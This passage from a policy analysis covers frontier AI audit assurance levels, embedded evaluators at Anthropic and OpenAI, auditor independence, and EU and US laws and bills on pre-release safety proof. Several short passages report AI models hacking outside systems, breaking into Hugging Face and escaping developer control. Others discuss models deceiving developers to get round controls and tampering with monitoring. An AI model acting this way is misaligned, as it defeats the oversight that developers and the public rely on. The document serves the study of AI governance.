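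The government can force a model off the market, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but the accord does not tie that power to a breach. In August Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the unpublished testing framework as "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants legislation, signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

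### How much an audit can establish

The accord leaves open how deeply an auditor should look. Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which rate how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. The levels differ mainly in how much access auditors get. With *black-box* access, auditors can only send a model questions and read its answers. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of how the model works, and *white-box* access lets them see everything.

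| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can catch | What can escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
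| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, chips, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

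In the invented case, AAL-1 auditors would question the model themselves with its filters switched off, but they would largely have to trust the company's account of the volunteer trial. AAL-2 auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and inspect the logs, so they could discover that half the volunteers gave up after ten minutes. They would also check that the model they examined was the one on sale.

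At AAL-3 the auditors could look at anything, so the company could not steer them away from an abandoned earlier trial in which volunteers had done better. AAL-4 auditors would assume the company might be lying. They would search its chips and computing records for a hidden version of the model, and several teams would check one another's work. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

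They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that existing practice had reached AAL-1 at best, that AAL-3 was very difficult, and that AAL-4 was infeasible. An AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.2% of the $500 million that the hypothetical developer hoped to earn, so expense is a poor reason for a large company to refuse one, though it could be a barrier for a small company.

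An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's finding, which may be narrow. Even if auditors established at AAL-4 that 50 volunteers failed the exercises, the model could still be dangerous. Auditors also cannot verify a vague claim, and Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague.

The paper recommends that a conclusion lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, and that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and would benefit from more demand for audits. This interest is a reason to check the paper's cost estimates, but it does not weaken the paper's account of what each kind of access can reveal.

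### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. That week California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

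| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to agreed claims |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
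| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes with them |
| Answer to redactions | METR can question them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain the limits of its work publicly |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It also reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's arrangement is the top one of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, although its subject, the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is closest to the invented case.

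The right to question redactions matters because readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides bad news. METR (2026) tried a version of this in March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then published its assessment of what the company had removed and why.

At OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits as essential. METR is running two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded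 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire is studying models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings.

The weakest point of these terms is access to people. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four has access to the company's internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

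An employee who knows that half the volunteers gave up may not want to say so if the company will hear of the conversation first. The risk is real at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Basu summarises, executives there brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

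METR's position at Anthropic seems to reach AAL-2 and approach AAL-3 in places. OpenAI's pilots have some of the deep technical access of AAL-2, but their limits on scope and interviews make unanticipated problems easier to miss. Neither company gave its evaluators the power to stop a release, so the evaluators' influence depends on someone else acting on what they publish.

### Does it matter who pays?

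Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee never depend on its findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still want the next contract. They suggest that audit firms avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue. Financial regulators often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too low for a field with so few clients.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each factory hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013. For a random group of factories, officials assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.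 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

An evaluator paid by a developer can be honest, but a regulator should give its reassurances less weight than its criticisms, because the criticisms go against its interest. Money is only one kind of dependence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI, has a link to a rival because Anthropic is one of its investors.

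In August, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it should not need a fee from any one developer, though who its donors are also matters. It still depends on developers for access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep it. This risk applies even to unpaid evaluators if the company can decline to invite them back.

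The remedies therefore have to cover selection and access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues list three alternatives, without choosing between them, namely payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. If a deep audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six signatories of the accord would cost $30 million, about a thousandth of the new funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. With such a levy, a regulator could assign the auditors itself, as officials in Gujarat did, and a statute could require developers to admit them. An auditor whose next assignment did not depend on the developer would have much less reason to overlook the volunteers who gave up.

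## What do present laws and bills require developers to show?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. The EU comes closest, because developers there must justify their release decision to an official body that can later restrict the model. American state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and avoid misleading people about it. The most detailed federal proposals would add a power to stop a model, but the government would have to show that it is dangerous. Liability law makes developers pay after harm occurs.

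| Law or proposal | What to show | To whom | How convincingly | Who bears the burden | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | That the developer has assessed and reduced the risks and, under the Code, that the rest are acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office | By criteria the developer writes, with a safety margin | The developer, though the Commission needs grounds to intervene | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
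| California, SB 53 (in force) | That the developer follows its published framework and does not mislead | The public and state officials | No standard for safety itself | The attorney general, who must prove a violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Almost the same as in California | The public and a new state office | No standard for safety itself | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
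| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus compliance in a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor and state officials | The auditor's judgement of compliance | The developer in the audit, the attorney general in court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | For an emergency order, an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | "Adequate evidence" | The Secretary | The order ends |
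| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge | Press accounts give no standard | The Commerce Department | The model stays available |
| Amodei's five principles | That safety measures have kept pace with the model's abilities | Government or licensed testers | No pass mark yet | Mostly the developer | The government can block training or release |
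| OpenAI's proposed government test | Nothing, beyond submitting the model | A federal testing centre | No pass mark with legal force | Nobody | Release can go ahead |
| Negligence | That carelessness caused the harm | A court, afterwards | More likely than not | The victim | No compensation |
| Strict liability | That the model caused the harm | A court, afterwards | More likely than not | The victim | No compensation |

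### Europe's written justification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption for a particular model but must supply the arguments. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour; to assess and reduce their systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

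The Act does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, partly fills that gap. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

Signatories write *risk acceptance criteria* for each of four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These criteria are normally measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories then add a *safety margin* to allow for testers who failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after the test, and people who defeat the safeguards. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included.

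The developer must explain to the AI Office, in a *model report*, why it finds the risks acceptable, how large the margins are and what foreseeable changes would invalidate its reasoning. This is close to a safety case because the developer has to argue from evidence to a conclusion about risk, but nobody has to accept the argument before the model goes on sale.

In the invented case, the developer might set its tier at "half of novices complete the exercises with the model's help" and report that none of its 50 volunteers did. That wide margin would be meaningless if the exercises were too hard for anyone, and the AI Office could ask how the company had allowed for that possibility. The weak point is that developers write their own criteria, so a company can choose a tier that its model is unlikely to reach.

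The developer has to justify releasing a model, but the Commission needs its own grounds to intervene. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and it can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk when that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict or recall a model.

The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, but the incident reporting duty in Article 55 covers the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying on the definition's wording alone could defeat the purpose of the duty. It notes that the Code calls for its commitments to be read in light of their purpose, given how fast AI is developing.

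### California's rule on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

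The law requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for it, so a company with a very high danger threshold complies as long as it applies that threshold. The law's ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk is broader and also applies to smaller frontier developers. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

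The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the invented developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. If it concealed that half the volunteers had given up after ten minutes, it would struggle to show good faith. If neither it nor its competitors had thought of adding an expert-assisted group, it could probably satisfy both conditions even if the claim later proved false. In practice, the exception brings back something like "reasonable care", the standard that weakened the state's vetoed 2024 bill.

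SB 53 does not assign the burden of proof for this exception. Under California's general rules of evidence, a party that relies on a defence normally has to show that it more likely than not applies.

The law sets explicit standards of proof only in its protections for employees. A worker who sues over retaliation must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the developer's forbidden conduct was a contributing factor in what happened to her. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This provision both shifts the burden and raises the standard, whereas Delaware's rule for conflicted directors only shifts the burden. Legislators could use the same approach for safety claims, so that once the attorney general showed that a developer had probably withheld a bad result, the developer would have to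 show by clear and convincing evidence that its model was below the threshold.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

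California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the profits from a release. In the earlier example of a company that gained $500 million by hiding a bad result, the penalty would have had to exceed $5 billion, or 5,000 times California's maximum, to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. The EU's 3% penalty would cost a company with $50 billion in turnover $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the chance of discovery were better than one in three.

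Violations are hard to detect in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies will avoid discussing catastrophic risk because they cannot mislead anyone by saying nothing. The compulsory summaries limit that tactic for large developers, but they can still avoid the subject in interviews and voluntary research, where companies have sometimes been most candid.

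The late amendments also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the loss of control alone would not count as a "critical safety incident". The incident would count if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour.

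### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first went further. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This rule governed the model's safety, and the attorney general could have enforced it before anyone was hurt.

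The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has no such prohibition. It closely follows California's law, repeating the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

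Some differences from California's law remain. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, which could, for example, make developers disclose how many volunteers dropped out of a trial.

In early July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, an audit requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as the first in any state to require such audits. They start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, but would probably still pass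 a weak test that the company ran as planned, as under the White House accord.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Much of the legal standard therefore comes from what companies were already doing. These laws still stop a company from quietly abandoning its policy, which it was free to do when the policy was voluntary.

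### Who would have to persuade whom in Washington

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan US House bill from July, is unusual in defining how safe a model must be. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is nearly the same as the error-cost formula. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge, at least every six months, whether they met it.

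The invented case exposes a gap in the definition. With a 4.5% chance of danger, releasing the model without biology filters carries an average loss of $450 million, against an average benefit of about $1.9 billion. The model passes, and the assessor has no ground to recommend filters as a necessary correction, although they would cost only $10 million and could prevent most of the loss. Britain's rule on reasonable precautions would require them. The bill would work better if it also required assessors to check whether a cheap safeguard was missing.

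The Secretary of Commerce, not the assessor, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would have to describe what it intended to do about the assessor's recommendations, and later regulations would settle when it had to act on them.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

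The government would formally bear the burden of proof. But the Secretary would also decide whether the Secretary had met it, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This burden is light, though heavier than the one officials faced in June 2026, when they took Fable 5 offline without giving written reasons. The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

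Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, a judge would decide whether the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developers could pay, would report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

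This puts the burden on the state in the full sense, because the model stays available if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the regulator in the invented case thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. On the earlier figures, release would carry an average loss of $3 billion against an average benefit of $1.4 billion, so the public would be better off without it. But if the judge applied the ordinary civil standard to whether the model was dangerous, the department would lose, because 30% is well short of "more likely than not". The judge might instead ask whether a 30% chance of danger is itself a "risk" of the forbidden kind, which would be much easier for the department to prove.

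The word "imminent" also makes the department's task harder. Someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon may need months to build it, so the attack would not be imminent in any ordinary sense when the model is released. If the developer has published the weights, a court order issued once the danger is imminent will come too late.

Anthropic does have reason to fear officials acting from hostility or on weak evidence. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. A judge would offer some protection. Anthropic would also be subject to the law it is drafting, which gives it an interest in a narrow trigger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

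Anthropic (2026) had offered lawmakers stronger options in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Under one, an agency could seek to bar a developer from deploying further models if the developer had not completed an independent evaluation, or if the evaluator had lacked enough time or access. The agency would have to show only that the evaluation was missing or inadequate, not that the model was dangerous. In the invented case, this would let the state hold back the developer's next model until an outsider had properly examined the current one. Press accounts of the October draft describe only the much narrower trigger of imminent risk.

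The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The June framework had accepted federal override only if Congress enacted rules at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the draft became public, Anthropic's chief executive proposed more demanding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives "an early outline" of legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing.

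The first principle would have developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it. The testing principle calls for government agencies or licensed outsiders to conduct compulsory tests, with the power to block models. The third would legally require the kind of employee-like access that METR now has at Anthropic.

The fourth principle would require developers to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors (Common Dreams). A waiting period is easy to enforce because neither side has to prove anything during it.

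The fifth departs furthest from the October draft. It would let the government block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Officials would no longer need to show that a disaster was imminent. A developer whose model had crossed a limit would have to show that its safeguards had improved enough, so inconclusive evidence would count against the developer. InfoCom also reports that states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, whereas the draft would displace some state rules.

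The principles are an outline, and how strict they are depends on limits that nobody has set yet. Anthropic's voluntary version is also milder. The company plans to try a 14-day wait, though it has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the principles replace the October draft or describe what Anthropic would accept if Congress wanted more.

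### Government tests without a veto

Some proposals would require developers to submit models for government testing but let them release the models whatever the result. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

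The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not let the department reject a model that does badly in the tests.

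The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft from June 2026, would rely on reports, mandatory outside audits and possible civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Senate leaders have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that none of the federal proposals had become law by late November.

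Government testing can change a developer's legal position even if the testers cannot block a release. Suppose testers told the hypothetical developer that its trial could not have detected a dangerous model, and it released the model anyway. The developer would find it harder to argue that its statement "our model cannot help a novice" was reasonable, which would weaken its defence in California. If a disaster followed, victims would have a government document showing that the company knew its trial was flawed.

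### Paying for the harm afterwards

The prospect of paying damages under liability law gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring them to prove that a model is safe before release. SB 53 does not itself make developers liable for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, describing this change from his earlier bill as "No liability". But both SB 53 and New York's law leave existing claims intact, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

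*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care. A company that neglects leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and safeguards against misuse, may greatly increase its exposure to liability. But the report finds considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply existing rules to AI, particularly when a third party misuses a model, and the answer may differ between states.

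A victim in the hypothetical case would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run a better safety trial, that this trial would have revealed the danger, that the company would then have withheld the model or added filters, and that the attacker would have failed without the model. Most of the evidence would be in the company's files. The company could also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm, but a developer that tests whether its model helps with biological weapons could hardly claim that it did not foresee that crime.

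Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 model bill would extend it to harms from AI. The institute argues, in part, that victims cannot prove fault when they cannot see how a company built and tested its model. Strict liability also covers decisions that a court would find hard to judge, such as whether to release a model at all.

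Under strict liability, investigators would still have to connect the attack to the model, perhaps through the attacker's conversations with it. If he ran a downloaded copy on his own computer, the developer would have no record of those conversations. Strict liability might also discourage some useful releases, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused while receiving only part of the benefit.

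A deeper objection to both kinds of liability is that money cannot compensate the dead and no company could pay for a pandemic. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion. On the earlier figures, an attack would cost $10 trillion, so the company could pay only 1% of the damage. Its expected loss would be $100 million, compared with $10 billion for the public. Even if every victim won in court, release would still make commercial sense up to an 83% chance of danger.

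Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect the model first. But the insurer would have no record of past losses to help it set a price, and no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it still has the money. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is the sort of event he had in mind. However, the US Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of more than nine times the actual loss. If a break-in cost its victim $5 million, punitive damages would usually be limited to about $45 million,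 less than a tenth of what the hypothetical release would earn.
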